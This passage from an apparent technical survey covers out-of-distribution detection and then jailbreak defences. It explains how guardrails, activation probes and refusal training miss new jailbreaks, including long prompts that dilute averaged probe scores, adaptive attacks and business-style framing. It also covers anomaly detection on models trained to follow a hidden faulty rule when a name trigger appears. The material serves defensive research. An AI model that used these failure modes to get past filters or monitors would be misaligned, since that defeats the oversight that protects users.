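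The *energy* score keeps some information that the probabilities lose:

*E*(*x*) = −log Σₖ exp(*f*ₖ(*x*)).

High energy counts as a sign of novelty. Logits of 1 and −3 also give a probability of 98 per cent, but their energy is −1.0, compared with −5.0 for logits of 5 and 1. Energy can therefore flag a picture that gives little support to any category. It doesn't help with the airplane above, because it measures the total support for the known categories, whatever produced it. The half-hidden cat has an energy of −2.5 and still scores as newer than the airplane.

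Other detectors ignore the logits and compare features. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a picture is from the centre of the nearest category:

*d*²(*x*) = min over *c* of (*e*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average of the features in category *c*, and the matrix Σ describes how much the features normally vary, separately and together. Dividing by this normal variation means that a small difference in a stable feature can count for more than a large difference in a variable one. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a difference of 3 in the first adds 9 to *d*², while a difference of 10 in the second adds 1.

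The *nearest-neighbour distance* is the distance from *e*(*x*) to the features of the *k*-th closest training example. The invented guard with two features used this distance, with *k* = 1, to decide whether a stored case was close enough. The distance indicates whether the training data contained anything with similar features, without assuming that each category forms a single cluster around a centre.

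The last family uses a *generative model*, which learns the distribution of the inputs instead of the boundaries between categories. The score is the likelihood *p*(*x*), the probability density that the model assigns to the input *x*, and inputs with low scores count as new.

### Why classifiers make poor detectors

None of these numbers is the probability that an input came from a different source, and Li and colleagues argue that this mismatch has no easy fix. They show the problem with features using a classifier that sorted airplanes, cats and trucks with 95 per cent accuracy. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537 at detecting dogs as new. To tell a cat from a truck, a network needs features that dogs also have. Its training did not reward learning how dogs differ from cats, so the features of the two overlapped almost completely.

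To measure how often this happens in larger models, the researchers built an *oracle*, a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and new images. A real detector can't be trained this way because it doesn't have the new images in advance. They used four networks trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand categories, and three sets of new images. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not fully separate new from familiar. Li and colleagues call the shortfall, 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, irreducible error. It is a limit only for linear classifiers, and a more flexible classifier might find differences that the oracle misses. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, a small neural network did hardly better than a linear classifier at finding the new data.

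Even when the features contain the difference, a detector may not use it. Most of a network's hundreds of features have nothing to do with what makes a particular set of images new. Li and colleagues used the new images to find the directions in which features vary most across the familiar and new images together, and kept the 32 to 256 directions that gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, and nearly closed the gap to the oracle for the two transformer networks.

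But the useful directions depended on the kind of new data. Keeping the 32 directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar objects made the detector worse at flagging textures and at flagging plants and animals. This is Goodman's problem again. The respect in which similarity matters depends on the new input, so a designer who doesn't know what will arrive can't tell which features to keep.

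Scores based on confidence fail in other ways. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the classifier is unsure how to label them even though they are familiar. When Li and colleagues used these scores to distinguish such photographs from new images, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures, which they had never seen, as about familiar photographs. The researchers then set thresholds that let 95 per cent of familiar images pass. Across 14 models and three sets of new images, the maximum softmax probability let through an average of 66.5 per cent of the new images. Energy and two other scores based on logits also let through more than 60 per cent.

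The numbers were even higher in a test with text. The classifier had been trained on many genres to predict whether one sentence follows from another. At the same kind of threshold, about 95 per cent of sentence pairs taken from image captions passed as familiar. A covariate shift like this one is a safety problem only if the system's answers get worse, and here the task was the same and the classifier may have classified many of the caption pairs correctly.

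### Attempts to repair them

One proposed fix is an *ensemble*, several models trained separately on the same data. If one model gives the airplane a 98 per cent chance of being a dog and another gives it 2 per cent, their disagreement is a sign that the input may be new, which a single model would not have provided. Li and colleagues object that such disagreement measures how much the models still have to learn about the familiar categories, so it would vanish with unlimited familiar data even though new inputs would still exist. They showed this with a method that represents uncertainty about a classifier's weights. As they added familiar data, the uncertainty shrank and the method got worse at detecting new inputs.

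That experiment varied only a final linear layer on top of fixed features, where enough data leaves just one good solution. Whole networks trained separately can agree on all the familiar data and still differ on other inputs, so real ensembles may remain more useful for detecting new inputs than the experiment suggests. However, they won't necessarily disagree about any particular new input.

*Outlier exposure* uses some new data during training. The network learns the familiar categories as usual, and also learns to spread its probability evenly over all of them when it sees an image from a separate set of outliers. The training minimizes

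average loss on familiar images + α × average loss on outliers,

where the target for every outlier is the even spread and α sets how much the outliers count. In Li and colleagues' test, this improved the detection of most kinds of new object, but not of handwritten digits, which look very unlike the outliers they had used. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10 per cent on familiar objects in altered images, such as blurred or noisy ones. The network had learned to be unsure about unusual pictures, including many it could otherwise have labelled correctly.

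Giving the classifier an extra category for "anything else" has a similar limit. The researchers trained such a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra category. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

Larger models are better at detecting new images but still miss many of them. With the largest logit as the score, ResNet-18, a small network, misclassified 85 per cent of the new images in the hardest set as familiar, compared with 45 per cent for a much larger model pre-trained on internet-scale data. The larger model still had more than 5 per cent irreducible error, and the best of six detectors performed worse than the oracle. Some of the gains from pre-training arose because the pre-training data included the supposedly new images.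 Detection improved sharply in those cases, but the images were no longer new to the network.

A more accurate classifier does not always lead to better detection. Li and colleagues found that accuracy and detection generally improved together across 54 models of many designs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 versions of a single design, ResNet-50, trained in different ways. Detection performance, averaged over 21 detectors, first rose with the classifier's accuracy and then fell. The best detector depended on the training method.

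### Later tests of the same argument

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) is the most direct response to Li and colleagues. It begins with a faulty test of a detector that switches off parts of a network and records how its features respond. On a collection of scanned documents, the detector had an AUROC of 0.326 for flagging memos as new, far worse than guessing. The detector was correct to treat memos as familiar, because the network had trained on them and the detector's set of familiar documents contained them, but the test counted this as failure. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

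A bad result can therefore come from the benchmark, but correcting the benchmark did not remove the gap that Li and colleagues describe. In 19 correctly built tests, a classifier that had seen labelled examples of the new data reached an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. The gap was small for memos, where the ordinary Mahalanobis distance reached 0.937 and the informed classifier 0.985. "Not detectable" is a better description of messages from a newsgroup about Apple hardware, where the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60 and the informed classifier 0.88.

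The 15 detectors in *MOOD* failed for the same two reasons that Li and colleagues had found in images. On some tasks, a classifier trained with examples of the new materials scored between 0.7 and 1.0, while the detector with the best average stayed near 0.5 or 0.6. The model's representation contained the information, but the detector didn't extract it. On other tasks, both were close to guessing because the representation had lost the difference between new and familiar materials. A better detection score can help only with the first kind of task.

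*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) shows how researchers can mistake a detector's ability to recognise one kind of new data for a general ability to detect new inputs. They often tune a detector on samples from a set of new images and then test it on other samples from the same set. This rules out memorisation of individual images, but a detector that has learned to recognise that set will still pass. The apparent improvement disappeared when detectors were tested on sets not used for tuning.

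### Why new data can look more probable than familiar data

Generative models can also fail to detect new inputs, even though they learn what the familiar data look like and not just how to tell their categories apart. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that these models can assign higher likelihoods to new kinds of image than to familiar ones. The researchers trained a model on small photographs of animals and vehicles and measured how many bits it needed per colour value to encode an image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The model needed 3.46 bits for unseen photographs of the same kind and only 2.39 for pictures of house numbers, a kind of image absent from its training data. Each picture has 3,072 colour values, so the difference comes to about 3,300 bits per picture, which means that a typical house number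 had a density roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical familiar photograph.

Two other types of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging five models didn't help. Images of one uniform colour had the highest likelihood. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the general pattern as higher likelihood for data simpler than the training set.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the spread of the colour values. House numbers and photographs have nearly the same average colours, but the house numbers vary less around that average. In effect, they lie near the middle of the photographs' range, where the density is high.

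A single colour value shows the effect. Suppose the model has correctly learned that familiar values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average logarithm of the density is then −1.42 for familiar values and −0.92 for new values with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The new values are more probable even under a perfect model of the familiar ones, and this small difference becomes very large when added up over thousands of colour values.

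The paper's mathematical argument relies on an approximation and covers one restricted class of models, but its predictions were correct. Making images greyer, which reduces their spread, raised their likelihood. The effect also occurred in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to the photographs than to the house numbers.

Familiar data can be almost absent from the point where the density is highest. If 3,072 values each follow the bell curve above, the density is highest where all of them are 0, yet practically every sample lies about 55 units from that point. The samples form a thin shell because there is far more volume at that distance than near the centre. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood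 is unusually high as well as unusually low. This detected the new data in several of the difficult cases.

What counts as typical still depends on the choice of features. Li and colleagues point out that the central point looks typical if one measures the average of all the values instead of the distance from the centre. They also imagine a collection with equal numbers of cats and dogs, but a thousand breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. Each cat breed is then about a hundred times as common as each dog breed, so every dog gets a much lower likelihood than every cat. Detecting other species would require a coarser description that leaves out breed.

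Researchers disagree about how much of the problem comes from the models. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) summarises two explanations. One is that the models make errors in estimating the distribution, and the other is that many image collections share low-level features, such as local patterns of pixels. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several attempted fixes, including ratios between two likelihoods and corrections for image complexity. It notes that they all still rely on one or a few numbers derived from the overall likelihood.

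Even a correct model of the familiar data can detect new inputs less well than a wrong one, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. Familiar values are normally distributed around 0 and new values around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A wrong model centred far below 0 flags larger values, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. If the new values were around −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.08. The best detector uses the ratio *p*(*x* | new) / *p*(*x*), but we can estimate only *p*(*x*) from familiar data.

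### What a detector can guarantee

How much anyone must know about the new data is a mathematical question. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied a learner that sees samples only from a familiar source. Later, a fraction α of the inputs comes from a new source. Leaving aside mistakes about which familiar category an input belongs to, the detector's error is

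(1 − α) × (share of familiar inputs flagged) + α × (share of new inputs accepted).

Detection is *learnable* for a collection of pairs, each with a familiar source and a new one, if a single procedure can get arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error on every pair, given enough samples from the familiar source.

No procedure can do this for every pair of sources, because some sources overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and new ones evenly from 0.5 to 1.5. If 10 per cent of inputs are new, the best rule accepts everything up to 1. If 90 per cent are new, the best rule flags everything above 0.5. The familiar samples are the same in both situations, so they can't show which rule to use.

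*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, shows that detection remains unlearnable even when sources don't overlap if the detector comes from a family of rules with limited flexibility, such as ordinary neural networks of a fixed size. Detection becomes learnable if there are only finitely many possible inputs and the family of rules is rich enough. It is also learnable with finitely many candidate familiar sources and a bounded range of inputs, but only under the *compatibility condition*. This condition requires that, for each familiar source, a single rule be nearly optimal on the familiar data and on every new source that could accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

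Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that more flexible rules don't solve the problem in general. For example, familiar inputs might be spread evenly from 0 to 1, while all new inputs fall on one exact value in that range that familiar inputs never take. No finite number of familiar samples is enough to identify the missing value. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no procedure can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) across all non-overlapping sources of familiar and new inputs, where α is the share of inputs that are new. If a tenth of inputs are new, this bound is 9 per cent, hardly better than the 10 per cent error of a detector that accepts everything.

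They also seek a weaker guarantee than Fang and colleagues, who study a *uniform* one, where a number of samples fixed in advance is enough for every pair of sources. Their *non-uniform* guarantee lets that number depend on the familiar source, as long as the procedure eventually stops with a good detector. It can be achieved under several natural assumptions.

| What the designer can assume | Non-uniform guarantee | Uniform guarantee |
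|---|---|---|
| New and familiar inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known width separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one of them changes smoothly, to a known degree | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex (it has no dents or holes) | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
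| As in the previous row, and familiar inputs do not pile up on the region's edge | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

When a gap of known width τ separates new inputs from familiar ones, the detector can accept an input if it lies within τ of some familiar sample and flag it otherwise. It never accepts a new input, because none can be that close, and its false alarms become rarer as samples fill in the familiar region. The invented guard with two features used this rule with a τ of 2 units. It failed because the request about the relative's savings lay 1.4 units from a safe case. The theorem's guarantee would have held only if the representation had kept every new kind of harm at least 2 units from familiar inputs, which an operator can't confirm from the familiar samples.

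### When the kind of change is known

The theorems concern the worst case, and designers often know more about their data than the theorems assume. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well in practice partly because real data and common benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a clear gap between familiar and new data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports high AUROCs for several detectors when the familiar data are small photographs of animals and vehicles and the new data are butterflies, handwritten digits or altered photographs. But the scores for different kinds of new data overlapped heavily, so a detector could raise an alarm without showing what kind of change caused it. This matters because an operator might want to respond differently to a flipped photograph than to an unknown object.

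Detecting a change is much easier if the designer can collect examples of it. Suppose a hospital's system reads scans from one type of machine, and the hospital knows that scans from a second type will sometimes arrive by mistake. Its engineers can train a classifier on both types, as Li and colleagues did for their oracle. Their test with an extra category also worked when the later examples resembled those in training, as bottles and cans resemble cups. If the hospital plans to change machines, though, Li and colleagues would usually prefer a model that reads the new scans correctly to one that only flags them.

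Detectors may also work best where they are most needed. Across the tasks in *MOOD*, detection tended to be better where the underlying model's predictions had got worse. Missing a change does little harm if the answers stay accurate. But this is a tendency across whole tasks in one scientific field, so it doesn't show that a detector will catch a particular dangerous input. Designers of prompt filters can also take little reassurance from it, because their adversaries choose what the next change will be.

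### Detecting unusual reasoning inside a model

A model can process an ordinary-looking input in a way its developers know nothing about. *Mechanistic anomaly detection*, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano described in 2022, aims to detect such cases by examining the model's internal activity rather than checking whether the input is unusual. A detector learns what this activity normally looks like on trusted examples and flags cases in which the model seems to reach its output differently, so nobody has to know in advance what the unusual process is.

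Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which they trained to answer questions in two ways. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, which included Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another group, which included Bob. The detectors first received only easy questions with names from Alice's group. They then had to pick out the cases with names from Bob's group among hard questions that used new names from both groups.

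The researchers tried detectors based on many kinds of evidence from inside the model. Some used the model's activations, and others estimated how much each part of the network contributed to the answer. The researchers turned this evidence into scores with methods such as the Mahalanobis distance and comparisons with nearby examples. The table shows the average AUROC across detectors and the best detector's AUROC for four of the tasks.

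| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Some were perfect on arithmetic. On the population questions, detectors that did well with Mistral were close to guessing with Llama, although Llama had learned to treat the two groups of names differently. An operator who had tested a detector only on arithmetic would not have found this problem.

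Even the good results may overstate how well the detectors recognise a way of reasoning. With only two names in the original data, a detector could succeed by checking whether "Alice" was missing. After Johnston and colleagues added more names, performance improved on only one of the tasks they compared and often fell sharply on the others. The detectors worked about as well when the correct method and the faulty rule gave the same answer, so they were not just detecting wrong answers. But they might have been responding to the type of name rather than the rule it triggered.

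Most of these detectors made the same distinctions, which limits what combining them can add. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of two different methods of scoring activations had a correlation of 0.97. Detectors based on the contributions of network parts were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes had slight success where the others failed. However, simply combining the two kinds of evidence did not improve detection.

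Detectors did modestly better when they could also use unlabelled examples from the test data, which mixed normal and anomalous cases. This resembles a service whose operators collect odd behaviour as it occurs and use it to catch similar behaviour later. Such examples don't help when an anomaly has to be caught the first time it occurs. Johnston and colleagues think the methods may already be useful where little is at stake, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and more realistic tests.

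## Filters and refusals facing unseen jailbreaks

Jailbreaks are much harder to stop than inputs that are new by accident, such as a hospital scan from a different machine, because somebody designed them to get past a safeguard. An attacker needs only one success. If a filter wrongly accepts 1 per cent of a new kind of harmful prompt, the chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 per cent. Attackers can do better still by learning from each attempt. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails, describes attacks that revise each prompt based on the model's last reply.

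For a guardrail that inspects prompts, the survey counts an attack as successful when

guardrail(*P*) = allow and judge(*R*, *G*) = true.

Here *P* is the prompt, *R* is the model's reply, and *G* is the attacker's harmful goal. The judge determines whether the reply serves that goal. The attacker therefore searches for prompts that the guardrail classifies as safe and the model still answers. A detector can guarantee good results if a known gap separates new inputs from familiar ones, but an attacker looks for inputs that close this gap.

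The survey also measures how many harmless queries a guardrail blocks, because one that blocked every prompt would stop every attack. It measures how much delay and memory the guardrail adds as well.

### Guardrails on prompts written for the test

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful aim as ordinary business or research. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best on the public prompts, classifying 91.0 per cent correctly, but classified only 33.8 per cent of the new ones correctly. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell the least, from 56.2 to 49.7 per cent.

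These figures come from two sets with different proportions of harmful prompts, 135 of 145 in the new set and 800 of 1,300 in the public one. A guardrail that lets nearly everything through will therefore score much worse on the new set, even if the new attacks are no harder to detect.

Young's counts let us compare results on the harmful prompts alone. The ranges for the new prompts allow for any result on the ten harmless ones. Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 90 per cent of the harmful public prompts but only 29 to 36 per cent of the harmful new ones, so its detection of harmful prompts did fall. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B appears to fall by 26 points, but it was poor at detecting harmful prompts in both sets, catching 21 or 22 per cent of the public ones and 19 to 27 per cent of the new ones.

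The small sample gives a margin of error of about 8 points, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's result. A bigger concern is that the new prompts reflect one researcher's ideas about what would get past a guardrail. One of Young's examples asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a question many people could have good reason to ask.

Qwen3Guard may also have seen the public prompts during training, in which case its 91.0 per cent score partly reflects memorisation. Young could not determine whether it had. The model might instead have learned the blunt style of public test prompts, or the new prompts might be harder. Testing the model on new prompts in the same blunt style would help separate these explanations. If it did badly on those too, memorisation would be the more likely cause.

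In 11 to 14 per cent of their responses, the guardrails Nemotron-Safety-8B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B wrote a substantive answer to the prompt instead of classifying it, a failure that accuracy figures don't describe. Both are language models, and some prompts led them to behave like ordinary assistants.

### What probes learn from their examples

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. Because the model already produces these numbers, a probe needs far less computation than a second language model.

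For *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven models, each time using one dataset of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on held-back prompts from the same two datasets, but much less accurate on prompts from other datasets. Wang and colleagues report losses of 15 to 99 percentage points, and their detailed results show that the losses were much larger on harmful prompts, which the probes mistook for harmless ones. Accuracy fell by 4 to 21 points on harmless prompts from a new dataset, and by 56 to 99 points on harmful prompts from two new datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B recognised only 0.4 per cent of the harmful prompts in one of those two datasets.

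To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar. For example, a question about making a weapon became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8 to 37 per cent of these prompts correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent, which showed that the probes had relied heavily on phrasing. They also reacted to alarming words, flagging 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions that contained them.

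The probes' training data contained little from which they could learn anything better. When every harmful example comes from one source and every harmless example from another, phrasing and harm occur together, so a probe can't learn from the examples which of them matters. The same problem arises when a system has to learn which features count towards similarity from cases in which the decisive feature never varies on its own. More varied training data should help, and a test on 18 datasets measured how much.

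### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on about 105,000 prompts from those 18 datasets. An ordinary test shuffles all the prompts together, trains on four fifths of them and tests on the rest, so every dataset contributes prompts to both training and testing. A classifier can then score better by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, especially since six of the datasets contain only harmful prompts and five contain only harmless ones. The source is easy to recognise, since a separate classifier identified it from the model's activations 89 per cent of the time.

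*Leave-one-dataset-out* testing removes this advantage. Fomin trained a probe on all the datasets except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 in the ordinary test to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Some of this drop may come from pooling the results. A different probe scores each omitted dataset, and the probes' scores may not share a scale. If they don't, the pooled AUROC would understate how well each probe ranks the prompts in its own dataset. But an operator would face a similar problem, because they would have to choose a threshold on known data and then apply it to prompts whose scores run higher or lower.

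The averages also hide large differences between datasets. At a fixed threshold, the Llama probes caught 99 per cent of one set of attacks on software agents but only 43 per cent of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Probes on a small Qwen model caught none of the same agent attacks. An operator could not have predicted these results from the near-perfect score on the ordinary test alone.

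Fomin tried seven standard methods for making classifiers depend less on the source of their data. The best raised average accuracy by 0.7 points, and one lowered it by 1.75 points. That one removed the directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, some of which apparently also carried information about harm. Removing 14 features that seemed to be shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that they caused the gap.

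Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, also stresses that leaving out a dataset does not simulate an attacker. Nobody revised the omitted prompts to get past this probe.

### Probes in Google's Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to filter because they closely resemble legitimate security work. The researchers found that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones.

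One reason filters miss new jailbreaks is that some average their scores over the whole prompt, which can hide a familiar harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose a probe gives each of the ten tokens (words or parts of words) in a harmful passage a score of 5 and every other token a score of −1, and flags a prompt when the average is above 0. A 20-token prompt containing the passage averages 2, so the probe flags it. In a 1,000-token prompt with the same passage, the extra tokens lower the average to −0.94, so the probe doesn't flag it.

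One of the new designs, MultiMax, computes several sets of token scores and adds together the highest score from each set, so harmless text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute the signal. However, a longer text is more likely to contain a token that scores high by accident. Even so, MultiMax handled long prompts better than existing probes. It did so without training on long prompts, which the researchers found would cost more than ten times as much for similar results. They concluded that a probe needs both a better design and varied training data to work across other kinds of change.

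They also combined a probe with a language model, using two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- if the probe's score is τ₁ or lower, the prompt passes;
- if the score is τ₂ or higher, the system flags the prompt;
- if the score is in between, the language model decides.

The combination sent fewer than 10 per cent of prompts to the language model and missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone, although the error bars are wide. This works well when the probe's mistakes fall in the middle range of scores, but a new attack that scores below τ₁ never reaches the language model.

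Google now uses such probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods cope with longer prompts but do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, made probes generalize better with little extra compute. After the user's message, the system adds a short instruction to classify the message, reads the activations at the end of that instruction, and then discards it so that the reply to the user doesn't change. They tested this on three models, leaving out one dataset at a time. AUROC improved in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, and the average rose by up to about 4 points.

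The class names hardly mattered for this gain. On Llama and Gemma models, asking for the class "A" or "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign". On Llama, adding an irrelevant sentence did not help. The instruction to classify seems to bring the representations of harmful prompts from different sources closer together, at least where they were scattered before. The largest gains came where the original probe was weak. On HarmBench, for example, the Llama probe's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.91. David and Fomin don't claim to have closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

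### Refusals that training fails to bring out

A filter and the model behind it can fail for different reasons. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can recognise new attacks. They trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse plainly worded harmful requests, then tested them with four kinds of jailbreak not covered in training.

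The researchers first took a single answer to each prompt, always choosing the most likely next token. They then sampled up to 128 answers per prompt and judged the best one. With 128 samples, the attacks' success rate fell by 60 per cent on average. They concluded that the models had enough knowledge to refuse, but that refusal training didn't reliably elicit it.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the 8-billion-parameter model. The last column is for a version that the same team trained to reason about safety.

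| Kind of attack | Refusal training, one answer | Refusal training, best of 64 | Reasoning training, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts collected online | 45.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Disguised text | 58.0 | 16.5 | 0.0 |
| Rephrased requests | 50.0 | 20.0 | 17.0 |
| Persuasive framing | 92.0 | 32.0 | 44.0 |

The sampling result is weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks. If a model refuses a certain attack only 5 per cent of the time, more or less at random, the chance of at least one refusal in 128 answers is 1 − 0.95¹²⁸, or 99.9 per cent. A perfect selector would then make the model look almost completely safe. The experiment therefore shows that refusal is among the model's likely responses, not that the model understands the danger each time. To use this method in practice, an operator would also need a judge that can pick out the safe answer, and that judge might fail on the same new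 attacks.

Another result from the same study supports the view that refusal training is at fault. The team increased the number of harmful training requests from 800 to 5,000 and the number of ordinary ones from 2,500 to 30,000. Three of the four new kinds of attack then succeeded more often against the 8-billion-parameter model, while rephrased requests succeeded less often. The success rate of prompts collected online, for instance, rose from 31.5 to 45.5 per cent. Adding more training examples of the same kind did not reliably extend the model's refusals to new forms of attack.

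Wang and colleagues explain this with a bound from the theory of transferring a classifier to new data. In simplified form,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + *d* + λ,

where *d* measures how far apart the training data and the new data are in the model's representation, and λ is an error that this type of model can't avoid. More training examples can bring the first term close to zero without reducing *d*. In the team's plots of a refusal-trained model's activations, plain harmful requests were clearly separate from harmless ones, but the jailbreaks were mixed in with the harmless requests. The model had learned where plain requests belong and had placed the disguised ones elsewhere.

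### Whether new attacks reuse old tactics

If most new jailbreaks recombine known tactics, a defender could store the tactics as well as the prompts. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard built partly on this idea. It keeps separate stores of past jailbreak prompts, harmful replies, and summaries of attack strategies that a program extracts from research papers. If the check on prompts misses an attack but the check on replies catches it, the system adds the prompt to its store of jailbreak prompts.

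The guard detected about 93 per cent of attacks at the prompt stage when protecting the model ChatGLM3-6B. But its stores already contained material from public jailbreak datasets and papers, so this result doesn't show how well stored tactics cover a new attack. Overall detection was lower, between 70 and 91 per cent, for two automated methods that search for a prompt that works against a particular model. When the guard started without the public jailbreak material, it went from detecting 3 per cent of attacks to detecting 80 per cent after about 90 attack prompts. This fast learning from examples depends on the check on replies detecting the first attacks.

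A direct test would remove one tactic from every store and then test the guard on two groups of new prompts, one combining the remaining tactics and one relying on the removed tactic. If the guard caught only the first group, stored tactics would be useful against new combinations of known tactics but not against new tactics.

### Training a model to reason about unfamiliar requests

A method called *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* produced the reasoning-trained model in the table above. GPT-4o first answers each harmful request, following guidelines to think in several steps, check its reasoning, score the safety of that reasoning from 0 to 1, and refuse based on the score. Two other models discard answers that ignore the guidelines or fail to refuse. The model in training then learns to produce the remaining answers without seeing the guidelines. Like CADA, the method teaches a model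 to reason before it refuses, but through imitation instead of rewards.

Training on reasoning steps alone did not always stop jailbreaks. In one comparison, jailbreak prompts collected online succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time after refusal training and 30.0 per cent after training on reasoning steps. Adding self-checks and safety scores reduced this to 11.0 per cent, and making the final answer depend on the score reduced it to 4.5 per cent. Without this dependence, one model gave its own reasoning a safety score of 0.0 but still produced the harmful answer.

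An automated attack that revises its prompts was much harder to stop. It succeeded on 96 per cent of requests to the refusal-trained 8-billion-parameter model and 68 per cent of requests to the reasoning model. Wang and colleagues examined the successful attacks and added a guideline about the tactic that most of the attacks used. The success rate against the reasoning model then fell to 14 per cent, but the guideline did not help the refusal-trained model. This suggests that reasoning helps a model apply new advice, although the tactic was no longer new because a person had already identified it.

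The method is also weaker than some alternatives against persuasive prompts. In a comparison on Llama 3 8B Instruct, these prompts succeeded 26 per cent of the time against the reasoning model, but only 2 to 4 per cent against models trained with two methods that directly change internal representations. The team also used Llama Guard 3 both to select training answers and to count successful attacks, so any harmful answers it misses could make the results look better than they are.

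### Flagging new prompts and learning from them

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lets the filter change after release. The filter is a small language model, with 137 million parameters, that learned to classify ordinary prompts as safe or unsafe. Its training also uses about 17,000 jailbreak prompts as examples of unusual input. After release, it measures each new prompt's Mahalanobis distance from the safe training prompts and from the unsafe ones. If the prompt is far from both groups, the filter flags it as out-of-distribution (OOD) and updates some of its own weights.

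The researchers applied ten jailbreak methods to unsafe prompts to create 1,050 attacks. The guard flagged 95.5 per cent of these as out-of-distribution. It then usually needed very few examples to learn a new kind of attack, reaching its best detection rate after a median of two updates across the ten methods, although the slowest took 38. Its performance on ordinary prompts barely changed.

The updates in this experiment used only attacks that the guard had correctly flagged. A working service would first have to separate these from false alarms. The published precision implies that the guard also flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary test prompts, or 3.5 per cent. If a service received 100,000 prompts, 100 of them new attacks, the guard would flag about 95 attacks and 3,500 other prompts at the same rates. If it learned to treat all of these as unsafe, most of its new examples would be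 mislabelled.

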